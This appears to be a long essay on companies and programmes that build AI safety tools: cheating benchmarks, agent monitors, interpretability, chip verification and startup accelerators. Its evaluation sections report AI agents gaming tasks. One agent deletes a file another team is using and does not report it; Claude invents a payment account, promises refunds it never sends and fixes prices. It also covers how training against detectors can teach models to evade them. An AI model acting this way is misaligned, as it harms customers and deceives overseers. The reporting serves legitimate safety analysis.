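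*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one, so it doesn't need a judge. This makes the scoring more reliable, but an agent that invents its own way to cheat may go unnoticed.

Finally, the testers repeat each task, because the same model may behave honestly on one attempt and cheat on the next.

### Gray Swan's tracker

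Gray Swan, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant is run five times. In a scenario that involves freeing up space in shared file storage, one agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

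A model's score is its average rate of cheating across the 25 scenarios. The last column shows what the standard error (how much a rate would vary by chance) would be if each model had 1,000 independent runs.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Standard error with 1,000 independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 0.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each | 0.6 points |
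| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 0.9 points |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 1.2 points |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 1.5 points |

The formula for a rate p measured over n independent runs is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error for GPT-6.2 Astra is √(0.008 × 0.992 / 1,000), or about 0.28 percentage points. For the two Claude models, it is √(0.041 × 0.959 / 1,000), or about 0.63 points. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate will contain the true rate roughly 95% of the time, which gives 0.2% to 1.4% for Astra and 2.9% to 5.3% for the Claude models. These ranges don't overlap, so Astra would clearly be ahead.

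The real results are less certain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. One likely reason is that repeated runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Suppose a model runs through 25 scenarios 40 times each, and cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others. Its rate over the 1,000 runs is 4%, but it would be 0% if the testers had left out that one scenario. Treating the scenarios as 25 observations gives a standard error of 3.9 points, which more repeats would not reduce.

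The tracker is therefore good evidence that Astra cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but weaker evidence of how the leading models rank. Even at Astra's low rate, a company whose agents attempt 10,000 tasks a day would have 80 cases of cheating a day if its tasks were as tempting as Gray Swan's.

The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models did well against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

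Gray Swan collects many of its attacks through public contests. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. An attacker can keep trying after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts (1 − 0.972^15).

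### Andon Labs' vending machines

Short tests can miss problems that appear only after an agent has worked for a long time. Andon Labs, a startup founded by two Swedish engineers, is best known for Vending-Bench, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, set prices and keep the machine stocked.

In the first published results, from February 2025, the best model ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in money and stock, but its worst run ended with only $476. One agent treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this kind of behavior occurs, but hundreds of runs would be expensive because each can use more than 20 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

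Andon Labs has tried the same thing in the real world. In 2025, it helped Anthropic set up a small shop in Anthropic's office for Claude to run. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost, and told some customers to pay into an account it had made up. More capable models have caused different problems. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to make as much money as it could in the simulation, promised customers refunds it never sent and agreed on prices with competitors. A developer who checked only the final bank balance would have seen an improvement and missed this behavior.

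### What free tools leave to sell

Much of the software for running evaluations is free. UK AISI provides Inspect, a toolkit that supplies the basic parts of a test, and Gabor and colleagues used it for some of their experiments. Anthropic has released Petri, which uses AI agents to probe other models for bad behaviour. Efroni published all his test environments and the records of what the agents did. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on another set of tasks, which allow shortcuts such as skipping a verification step.

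A customer with good engineers can build most of a testing system from free parts within weeks, which leaves less for a startup to charge for. Paid companies can still sell private test questions, skilled human attackers, and staff who know how tests go wrong. Private questions are probably the most valuable, because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

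Outsiders can't check whether private test questions are any good. A tester could let a few independent researchers inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, then retire and publish some of them each year.

### How interpretability software works

A model that behaves well in a test may still be hiding something, or may have recognised the test. Interpretability researchers look for evidence of either inside the model.

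They begin by recording the language model's activity. As the model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers. At two bytes per number, storing these lists for a million tokens from one layer takes about 8 gigabytes.

The next step is to find patterns. A single number rarely means anything by itself, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a few reusable patterns called features:

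x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the recorded list and b is a fixed starting point. Each d is a feature's direction, itself a list of 4,000 numbers, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(size of the rebuilding error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Because none of the f values can be negative, the second term penalises the network for using many features at once. A higher λ leaves fewer features active, which makes those features easier to study but the copy less accurate. Researchers are still changing the method. For example, Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

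To name a feature, researchers or an AI model read the passages in which it is most active. If most are about customers getting their money back, they might call it "refunds". They then check the name by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The name may still be wrong, because the feature could respond to polite complaints of all kinds.

Finally, the researchers add some of the feature's direction, d, to the model's activity, x, replacing x with x + αd, where α sets the strength. If the model then starts offering refunds, the feature helps to cause that behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it. In 2024 Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge so far that Claude claimed to be the bridge. Many features have less effect. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts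 of the model help predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### Goodfire

Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, is the best-funded startup selling this kind of work. One of its founders, Tom McGrath, previously helped start Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The company raised $7 million in 2024, $50 million in 2025 (including a small investment from Anthropic), and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its first main product, Ember, let customers see a model's features and turn them up or down. Goodfire also works directly with companies and research institutes on their models.

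Goodfire and the Japanese company Rakuten built detectors that find personal information by reading a model's internal activity. They cost far less to run than having a second large AI model check every message. Goodfire also used internal signals as a reward during training and reported that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, became 58% less likely to make up facts. Goodfire and the Arc Institute found features in a model trained on DNA that corresponded to known biological structures, such as the parts of a gene that carry instructions for proteins.

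These results show that interpretability can produce something customers want. They are weaker evidence that it can detect a powerful model hiding its goals, because none of the three models had a reason to hide anything. Goodfire also can't inspect the internals of Claude or GPT without permission, because their developers keep the weights secret. Its customers are therefore mainly organisations that train their own models or use open ones, unless a large laboratory hires it.

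Free tools are strong competitors here too. TransformerLens records and changes a model's activity, Neuronpedia lets anyone browse features and their names, and Google DeepMind has published ready-made sparse autoencoders for its open models. Simple methods often work well, which makes it even harder to charge for complicated ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell it was being tested, where simply steering the model's internal activity worked better than more complex techniques.

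### Anthropic wants results within 18 months

The large laboratories are moving closer to the practical work that Goodfire sells. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it could make measurable progress.

Anthropic made a similar announcement a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. The team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of several reasons is concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less and less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without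 writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to work out why its models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems.

Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has been more successful than explaining every mechanism, and Anthropic is starting to base monitors it already runs on these translations. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

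Anthropic's decision is encouraging for companies that sell monitors, because a leading laboratory now thinks it needs such tools. But Anthropic can build its own, using models that outsiders can't access. A startup's best opportunity may be to sell monitors to the many companies that run open models and have no interpretability team. The decision also leaves less money for slower research, which would be a serious loss if researchers need a fuller understanding of models to catch one that has learned to fool quick detectors.

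### Proving where a chip is

Lucid Computing wants to verify AI chips without having to trust their owners. It would combine evidence of where a chip is with evidence of what it is running.

To check the location, a trusted computer sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

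maximum distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a computer in Singapore within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. That rules out mainland China, about 2,000 kilometres away, but not neighbouring Malaysia. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer. Trusted computers in several cities can narrow down the location, although slow internet connections make every estimate less precise.

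To show what it is running, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software as it loads and also signs that with its key. A checker compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. Even a small change to the software produces a different fingerprint. Some commercial processors and AI chips already support this process, called remote attestation.

Both proofs fail if somebody steals the key. A smuggler could put a stolen key in a cheap computer in Singapore and use it to respond in place of a chip in another country. In the TEE.fail attack, published in 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors using less than $1,000 of equipment, and showed that they could also undermine Nvidia's protections for AI chips. They needed physical access to the machine, which the owner of a smuggled chip would have. So a system like Lucid's remains unproven against the people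 most determined to defeat it.

A fingerprint also reveals little about what someone is using the software for. An approved training program can produce a harmless translation model or a dangerous hacking model. Checking an international limit on AI training would require further evidence, such as how much computing power and what data were used to train each model. And if a chip stops responding, an inspector can't tell whether it has broken down or been moved.

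Lucid also has to compete with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built its own optional software for checking chip locations. Nvidia knows its hardware better than any startup can, but governments may prefer a checker that doesn't profit from chip sales.

The same kind of protected hardware may help with evaluations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for private benchmarks. In principle, a model can answer secret questions inside such an environment without the developer seeing the questions or the tester seeing the model's weights. This would make it much harder to train a model on the test.

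### Who pays for these tools

AI laboratories are the most obvious customers for evaluations. They need to find problems before releasing a model, and often want outsiders to find the ones their staff have missed. But there are only a few large laboratories, and each can build its own tools or switch suppliers.

Companies that use AI agents are a much bigger potential market. A bank whose agent can move money has good reason to monitor it, whatever the bank thinks about AGI. Apollo Research, known for testing whether AI models scheme against their developers, now offers a monitoring product called Watcher. The best-selling products will probably deal with leaked data and deleted files, which are not the dangers that worry safety researchers most, but the same monitoring might also catch an AI system trying to avoid human control.

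Governments buy tests of AI systems and sometimes help pay for new ones. In spring 2025, UK AISI and Gray Swan held a month-long contest to attack AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, succeeded 62,000 times, and won $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). That is less than $3 in prize money per successful attack, far cheaper than employing enough experts to find them all.

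Governments matter even more for chip verification, because few owners would pay to prove where their chips are unless a rule or a customer required it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips.

Audit laws could create steadier demand for safety tools and services. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that Illinois's SB 315, signed that month, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California and New York require these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but a well-written document can meet those requirements more easily than it can satisfy an auditor. Auditors will need tests, records of what agents did, and people who can interpret both.

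The market for audits may be small. If ten developers each spent $3 million a year, the total would be $30 million, and a company that won a third of it would have revenue of $10 million. That could support an excellent small firm, but it's far too little for the billion-dollar success a venture fund needs. A startup might do better by selling software to all the auditors, or by using its audit work to win customers among ordinary businesses.

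Developers have also begun to accept deeper checks voluntarily. In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least quarterly. The assessments would first cover how companies monitor their internal agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for the evaluators to verify or disprove.

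Cotra worries that talk of auditing has come too early. Companies don't yet make standard claims that could be clearly disproved, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's accounts because people already agree on what counts as revenue. An AI auditor in 2028 may be able to confirm that a company followed its own safety plan without knowing whether the plan is good enough. That would still be useful, because a company that breaks its own rules is unlikely to be careful about anything harder.

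### Do the tools speed up AI?

Tools that make AI safer often make it a better product. When Goodfire stops a model from inventing facts, the model becomes easier to sell. A simulated business used to find where an agent fails can also be used to train it. Similarly, safety researchers did much of the early work on training models from human feedback, a method that helped make ChatGPT so popular. Critics conclude that some safety companies are helping AI developers go faster.

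The usual reply is that developers would solve these problems anyway because their customers demand it. There is a lot of truth in this, but if a laboratory would have built the same tool a month later, the startup deserves as little credit for making AI safer as it does blame for speeding it up.

A tool's value for safety depends on whether it helps safety work more than capabilities work. If it brings dangerous AI forward by one month and the methods for controlling it forward by six, the world gains five months of preparation. Nobody can measure these effects well, but a buyer or investor can make a reasonable guess from the product. Chip verification does almost nothing to make a model more capable. A private test for cheating probably helps safety more than capabilities, while an environment that rewards an agent for making money could easily do the opposite if a developer trains on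 it. Companies such as Andon Labs could refuse to sell their environments for training, though they would lose revenue.

Using a safety tool to train a model can also make the tool less reliable. If a developer rewards a model whenever a detector finds no sign of lying, the model may learn to be honest or to lie in ways the detector misses. Running the detector on a frozen copy of the original model makes evasion harder, because the training can't change the copy. Keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for checking would be safer still.

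### Can testers stay independent?

Testers often need money, model access, or permission to publish from the companies they test. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they fear the findings could reveal trade secrets. That concern is legitimate, but a company could also use it to justify removing embarrassing findings.

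Gray Swan illustrates the problem. According to Faisal, the company funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. OpenAI's models took the top four places in Gray Swan's cheating test. This doesn't mean the test favoured them, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, but a sceptical customer would want someone without ties to OpenAI to repeat the test.

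Evaluators have proposed rules to limit their conflicts of interest. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control and that their payment not depend on the findings. It also asks that they not be owned by frontier companies or have other significant business with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of this and says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic has given employee-like access to a team from the non-profit METR, which will publish its results.

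Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a business partnership that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. That is hard to reconcile with the letter's rule about other significant business, even if the evaluation staff are not involved in the partnership.

The rules also have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that a longer standard from the same forum overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under review, whose father's charity funds the work, and who receives a lucrative job offer from the company halfway through. Even an evaluator with none of these ties may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings if the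 company can deny it access the next year.

Evidence from another industry suggests that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit don't pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

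AI audits are harder to recheck than measurements of chimney smoke, but a state could copy most of this system. Illinois has until 2028 to consider how much of it to adopt. Developers would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign each one an auditor, and a second auditor would repeat a sample of the tests. Auditing startups would have less reason to please developers. They would also lose some freedom to choose their customers, and a poorly run public body could assign incompetent auditors.

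## Programmes that help founders start defensive companies

The people best qualified to start these companies often have good jobs already. Since 2024, several programmes have tried to turn AI researchers and engineers into founders. EF gave the people in Clifford's def/acc programme 12 weeks to find a co-founder and an idea. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives people five days, and a London hackathon in 2025 gave participants 12 hours. Seldon takes teams that are ready to build a company, while the non-profit Catalyze Impact helps people found charities and research groups as well as companies.

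### Recruitment

EF normally recruits only individuals, but for def/acc Clifford was also willing to take a very small number of existing teams. He opened applications in May 2024 for a September start. The programme's advisers included former Google head Eric Schmidt, RAND's Jason Matheny and Kate Bingham, who ran Britain's Vaccine Taskforce during Covid. An introduction from one of them could help a startup that planned to sell mainly to a government more than EF's money would.

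BlueDot Impact finds most of its candidates on its own courses. When it announced its second Incubator Week in autumn 2025, it had over 2,000 applications for its two feeder courses. Doing well on a course shows that someone can think carefully about AI risk, but not that they can sell a product.

Two EF interns, Prince and Josh, organised the hackathon in two weeks, and BlueDot provided most of the money. They called it an "AI security" hackathon because they thought "safety" would appeal to fewer people. Over 160 people registered for about 30 places, but the organisers still worried for a couple of days that their admission standards were too strict, and they messaged more people on LinkedIn to fill the places.

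Many people want a job in AI safety, but far fewer are willing and able to start organisations that would hire them. BlueDot and the two interns say that more talented people want to work in the field than existing organisations can hire, yet Seldon's first worry about its second programme was that it might not find enough good founders.

Many people who could found defensive companies also have offers from AI laboratories. Seldon Labs cites founders joining laboratories as one way its recruitment could fail. Suppose an engineer can earn $600,000 a year at a laboratory, including shares, or $100,000 a year as a founder. Over five years, she would earn $2.5 million less as a founder. If the startup has a 10% chance of success and she would own 25% of it at the time of sale, it would have to sell for $100 million for the two choices to pay equally well on average (0.1 × 0.25 × $100 million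 = $2.5 million). Even then, she would have a 90% chance of ending up $2.5 million worse off.

Someone who cares about safety may accept that. But laboratories employ safety researchers too, so she may feel that she can work on safety without giving up the higher pay. BlueDot advises people in this position to consider how easily someone else could do their current job. By that standard, a laboratory's best safety researcher should probably stay, while someone doing routine work there has much less reason to. The laboratories also attract people who run these programmes. Clifford now leads international affairs at Anthropic and is EF's non-executive chair.

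### Finding a co-founder

EF is unusual in encouraging people to start companies with strangers. In McKinsey's *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, Clifford recalls that Silicon Valley advised the opposite. EF selects a large group of people, gives them time to try working together, and expects many of the partnerships to fail. *Entrepreneur First London* (gregario, 2019), a participant's account of an earlier cohort, reports that staff began by telling new arrivals that most of them would not make it to the end.

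BlueDot Impact had trouble doing something similar in a week. In 2025, it invited seven people to London for an intensive version of its course, then told them on the first day that the week would be more like an incubator. It hoped to produce at least one pair of co-founders, but wrote afterwards that it was clear by day one that none of the participants would start something together. The group included technical people, policy specialists and generalists with different interests, and BlueDot had not selected them for how well they might work together.

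Although the week failed by its own main measure, it produced six documents that each set out a problem and a possible solution, on subjects such as data centre security. Two participants arrived wanting to sell AI agents and left with a plan to stop sleeper agents, which are AI models that behave well until something triggers hidden bad behaviour. BlueDot also gave £50,000 to Exona, a startup that came out of the week and prices the risks of AI models. Within about a month, Exona had raised more money and was hiring.

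Small groups have a serious disadvantage in matching co-founders. Seven people can form 21 pairs, while 30 can form 435. If 1% of pairs would make good co-founders, a group of 30 would contain about four such pairs on average and a group of seven would contain 0.21, so about four in five groups of seven would have none. Careful selection can improve these odds, but a week is little time to find out whether a stranger is honest about money or gives up easily.

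BlueDot Impact now asks applicants to its *Incubator Week* to bring a friend, colleague or early co-founder, and only occasionally accepts people who apply alone. It argues that most people have already met their future co-founder, and that inviting someone to a free week in San Francisco is easier than asking them to leave their job. This seems sensible, though it favours people who already have ambitious friends in the field. BlueDot pays $2,000 to anyone who refers a successful applicant.

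Catalyze Impact also tried to match founders. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* described a plan to bring up to 20 people to London in the first half of 2024 and pair researchers with experienced entrepreneurs. The programme ran that winter instead, and its call for applicants, *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open*, offered them the chance to "thoroughly test" possible partners. Seven of the 11 organisations that took part still listed only one founder when Catalyze Impact introduced them to funders. Some may have found partners later, and one person can run a small research project, but this is a poor result for a programme that had listed co-founders first among its benefits.

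### The first money

Half of EF's $250,000 investment bought 8% of the company. The other half was a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), which turns into shares when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. It included a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitled EF to any better terms the company later gave another SAFE investor.

For example, if a later investor's SAFE valued the company at $5 million, EF could invest its second $125,000 at the same valuation and get 2.5%. It would then own roughly 10% in total, before new investors reduced everyone's share. That is a large stake for $250,000, but EF had also paid the founders to look for an idea when most investors would not have agreed to meet them.

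With $250,000, two founders who each take a salary of $60,000 a year and together spend $30,000 a year on everything else could work for 20 months. That is long enough to build and sell a first version of most software, but the money would not pay for a vaccine's clinical trial.

Microsoft, which became the programme's exclusive cloud partner, offered startups in the cohort up to $350,000 in Azure credits. The offer was worth more than EF's investment, but startups could spend the credits only on Azure. They would help a company that trains AI models much more than one that needs laboratory equipment.

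BlueDot gives grants and takes no shares, so non-profits can accept them as easily as companies can. According to a May 2026 listing on the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board*, teams that pitched well on the last day of the week received $5,000 immediately and up to $45,000 more after two weeks of progress. The best teams could eventually receive $200,000. BlueDot now says it can pay up to that amount within two weeks. The older system of small early payments has some merit, because two weeks of work may show more about a team than a pitch does.

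Catalyze pays founders a stipend and introduces them to a network of donors and investors. Seldon invests in its teams at the start of its programme and helps them find customers and further investors.

### What became of the def/acc cohort

EF has not published a list of companies from the 2024 programme, so it is hard to say how they fared. TamperSec, a confirmed participant, is developing a secure box for AI hardware that deletes a secret key if anyone tampers with the chips inside. Its founder, Jonathan Happel, names def/acc among four programmes and funders that supported the company. In early 2025 he was looking for up to $2 million, eight times what EF offers, and jonathan h advertised three jobs at TamperSec.

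The rest of the cohort would have been ready to raise money in early 2025. Entrepreneurs First presented several companies with defensive products at its demo day that April. HelmGuard AI sold cybersecurity, Parakeet Security protected AI systems that talk to people, and Mutable Tactics had beaten 75 teams in a Danish-Ukrainian counter-drone competition. The demo day also included companies making video adverts and talking toys, and EF did not say which companies had come through def/acc, so any of the defensive ones could have come from an ordinary EF cohort.

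Tech.eu's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork* (2026) reports that HelmGuard raised a $7.3 million seed round in September from investors including EF. SecurityWeek's *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security* says the company was founded in 2024, which would fit the timing of the def/acc programme. But EF's profile of HelmGuard doesn't mention def/acc either. It stresses that the chief executive, John Daley, had led a $200 million cybersecurity deal at Palantir, so he may not have needed much help to start a security company.

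HelmGuard's product has also changed since April 2025, when the company advertised a "cybersecurity superintelligence platform". It now mainly sells AI agents that check whether banks, insurers and other regulated companies are managing their risks properly, replacing questionnaires and manual reviews. The product is useful, has obvious customers and may prevent some break-ins, but its connection to the dangers of AGI is much weaker than TamperSec's. Whether or not HelmGuard belonged to the cohort, it shows how a security startup can succeed by moving towards ordinary business demand.

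A second def/acc cohort probably never ran. Microsoft's announcement invited people to register for "future cohorts" with James Richards of Entrepreneurs First (EF), but Clifford's own biography mentions only the 2024 programme. At its April 2026 demo day, EF presented AI tools for dental clinics, building estimates and inheritance, and a maker of carbon-fibre drone frames, with no apparent defensive theme.

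The hackathon also suggests that def/acc had become a lower priority at EF. Richards encouraged one of the interns to do something ambitious, but they at first organised the event without EF's explicit permission and did not expect it to make money. Clifford had promised to run def/acc personally and advise every team. That probably attracted good applicants, but it made the programme hard to repeat once he had other work.

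### Seldon's two groups

Seldon's first group of companies, which included Andon Labs, has the best published results. Together they raised over $10 million, and some won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. Seldon also cites press coverage, but the contracts matter more because AI laboratories chose to pay for these tools even though they can build many such tools themselves.

If Seldon's first group had four companies, they raised an average of a little over $2.5 million each. Entrepreneurs First (EF) says its companies typically raise between $1 million and $7 million soon after pitching in San Francisco. The defensive companies in Seldon's group therefore seem to have raised about as much as EF's ordinary startups, which is encouraging for founders who feared that a safety mission would put investors off.

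The second programme ran from January to April 2026. Seldon aimed for five to ten teams and got six, including 0labs, WeaveMind, Gutenberg and Luthien. It announced that the teams would present autonomous cyber defence for critical infrastructure, new ways of controlling AI, and monitoring that supposedly outperformed Anthropic's Opus model at 1% of the cost. Seldon has not published how much the teams have raised or whether they have customers. Eight months is long enough for some of them to have closed a funding round, so this would be a good time for Seldon to publish an update.

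### BlueDot's rising total

According to the May 2026 listing, BlueDot's first three Incubator Weeks led to 11 companies and more than $500,000 raised. An AI model wrote the listing's text, so the details may be unreliable. The total could also include very little outside money, since BlueDot's standard $50,000 grant would come to $550,000 if all 11 companies had received it.

By November, BlueDot reported 50 past participants and over $10 million in external funding. That averages at least $200,000 per participant, and the total is a twentyfold increase in about six months. The earlier and later totals may not cover the same kinds of funding or the same number of weeks. One or two companies could also account for most of the increase, as is common with startups. If one company raised $8 million and ten others raised $200,000 each, the average would be over $900,000 but the median only $200,000.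 BlueDot could show what a typical company raised by publishing the median.

Its alumni are working on problems such as whether AI models resist being shut down, how to detect poisoned training data, and how to find undeclared computing power for a treaty. This work is more closely related to the dangers of advanced AI than that of most companies at EF's demo days. But it has few customers, and BlueDot thinks a non-profit is the best form for many AI safety projects. Its results are therefore better evidence of whether people can start safety organisations than of whether they can start safety businesses.

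### Which of Catalyze's 11 survive

Only three of the 11 organisations in Catalyze's first programme were set up to make a profit. These were TamperSec, Netholabs and a third company that was building AI agents for safety research. Netholabs records the brain activity of mice to build faithful computer models of brains. The other eight organisations were, or expected to become, non-profits. They included More Light, which protects people who report wrongdoing at AI laboratories, and a fellowship for laboratory employees. Only TamperSec's product fits easily under defensive accelerationism, though much of this work may be valuable.

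Ten of the 11 said how much money they wanted, about $5 million to $6 million in total. Anchor Research, which tests how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks, would have settled for $50,000. TamperSec wanted $2 million, over a third of the total.

Catalyze has not published what happened to each organisation. Luthien, which develops tools for using AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, was still active in April 2026, when it was due to pitch at Seldon's demo day. A year earlier, its founder had described it as definitely a non-profit, so it may have changed its plans, or it may have hoped to meet donors there. According to Catalyze Impact's *The Program*, Catalyze had helped about 15 organisations by March 2026, most of which had raised six or seven figures. If at least eight of them raised at least $100,000 each, the total is at least $800,000, but it could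 be many times higher.

The number of organisations grew by only about four in the year after the first programme. Catalyze now focuses on supporting founders individually. This suits people who already know what they want to build, but founders lose the chance to meet possible partners in a cohort.

### The results side by side

A dash in this table means that the programme has not published the figure.

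| Programme | Entrants | Organisations | Money raised | Evidence of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF def/acc, autumn 2024 | — | At least 1 | — | TamperSec was hiring in early 2025 |
| Seldon, first group | At least 4 teams | At least 4 | Over $10 million | Andon Labs was active in 2026 |
| Seldon, early 2026 | 6 teams | 6 | — | — |
| BlueDot, first three weeks | 7 people in the first | 11 | Over $500,000 | — |
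| BlueDot, total by November 2026 | 50 people | — | Over $10 million | — |
| Catalyze, winter 2024/25 | — | 11 | — | Luthien was active in April 2026 |
| Catalyze, total by March 2026 | — | About 15 | Six or seven figures each for most | — |
| London hackathon, 2025 | About 30 places | A dozen teams for the day | £2,000 in prizes | — |

Adding up the columns would count some companies more than once. TamperSec appears under both EF and Catalyze, and Luthien under both Catalyze and Seldon. If TamperSec raised $1 million, each of its four early supporters could truthfully include that sum in its total, and a donor who added the totals together would count $4 million. The hackathon teams are also not companies. Their members had 12 hours to build something that improved AI safety and could become a large business, such as a detector for AI-generated voice fraud. Such an event is a cheap way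 to find people worth talking to again, and the organisers planned another for November.

The organisations are also at different stages. Andon Labs had already been through Y Combinator, the best-known startup accelerator, before it joined Seldon, while some of BlueDot's participants arrived without an idea. A programme that takes companies at a later stage will nearly always report more money per company, which does not show that it helped them more.

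### What would have happened anyway

Comparing a programme's founders with the applicants it rejected can overstate its effect, because it chose founders who already looked likely to succeed. Suppose a programme accepts the ten best of 200 applicants. Six of the ten (60%) go on to raise money, compared with 19 of the 190 rejected applicants (10%). If five of the ten would have raised money without any help, the programme led to only one extra company raising money.

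This selection bias affects every result in the table. None of the programmes has published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Catalyze had over 200 applicants for its first programme, and the hackathon had over 160, so the people they admitted were probably well above average to begin with.

Seldon has tried to estimate its own effect. In reply to a question from Charbel-Raphael Segerie on Seldon's funding page, co-founder Esben Kran wrote that Seldon had been responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in its companies. That minimum is less than 6% of the $10 million they raised. Kran added that Workshop Labs credited Seldon with the success of its funding round, so the true share could be much larger.

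Kran thought the biggest benefit was blocking a predatory investor who "may have had a 40% chance" of destroying a company's mission within two years. Nobody can check this, because the investment never happened. His claim that Seldon helped companies become public benefit corporations is easier to check, because each has a charter that anyone can ask to see. Kran's answer is more specific than most accelerators would give, but he wrote it while raising money for Seldon.

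Bos and Mick (2025), who were recruiting new staff at the time, reported in *Catalyze's pilot program* that participants said Catalyze had sped up their progress by 11 months on average. Founders can't know how long they would have taken alone, and they have reason to be generous to an incubator that introduces them to funders. If the estimate were true of all 11 organisations, Catalyze would have added about ten years of organisational work (11 × 11 / 12), a very good return for one winter.

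A New York University study found that up to 80% of accelerators leave startups worse off, according to Beyatte's *Most accelerators make startups worse. What do the good ones do?* (2026). A bad programme can take shares and months of the founders' time in return for poor advice. Beyatte writes that the good ones teach founders to take product-market fit seriously, which means making something that many customers want. This advice may draw a defensive startup away from its original purpose, since customers may want a compliance tool instead.

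Juanita González-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee got better evidence on Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator, by comparing applicants who scored just above its cut-offs with those just below. These applicants are nearly equal in quality, so a later difference between them probably comes from the programme. Cash and office space alone had no detectable effect, but companies that also received training and mentoring did better. If the same holds for defensive companies, Clifford's advisers may have mattered more than EF's money.

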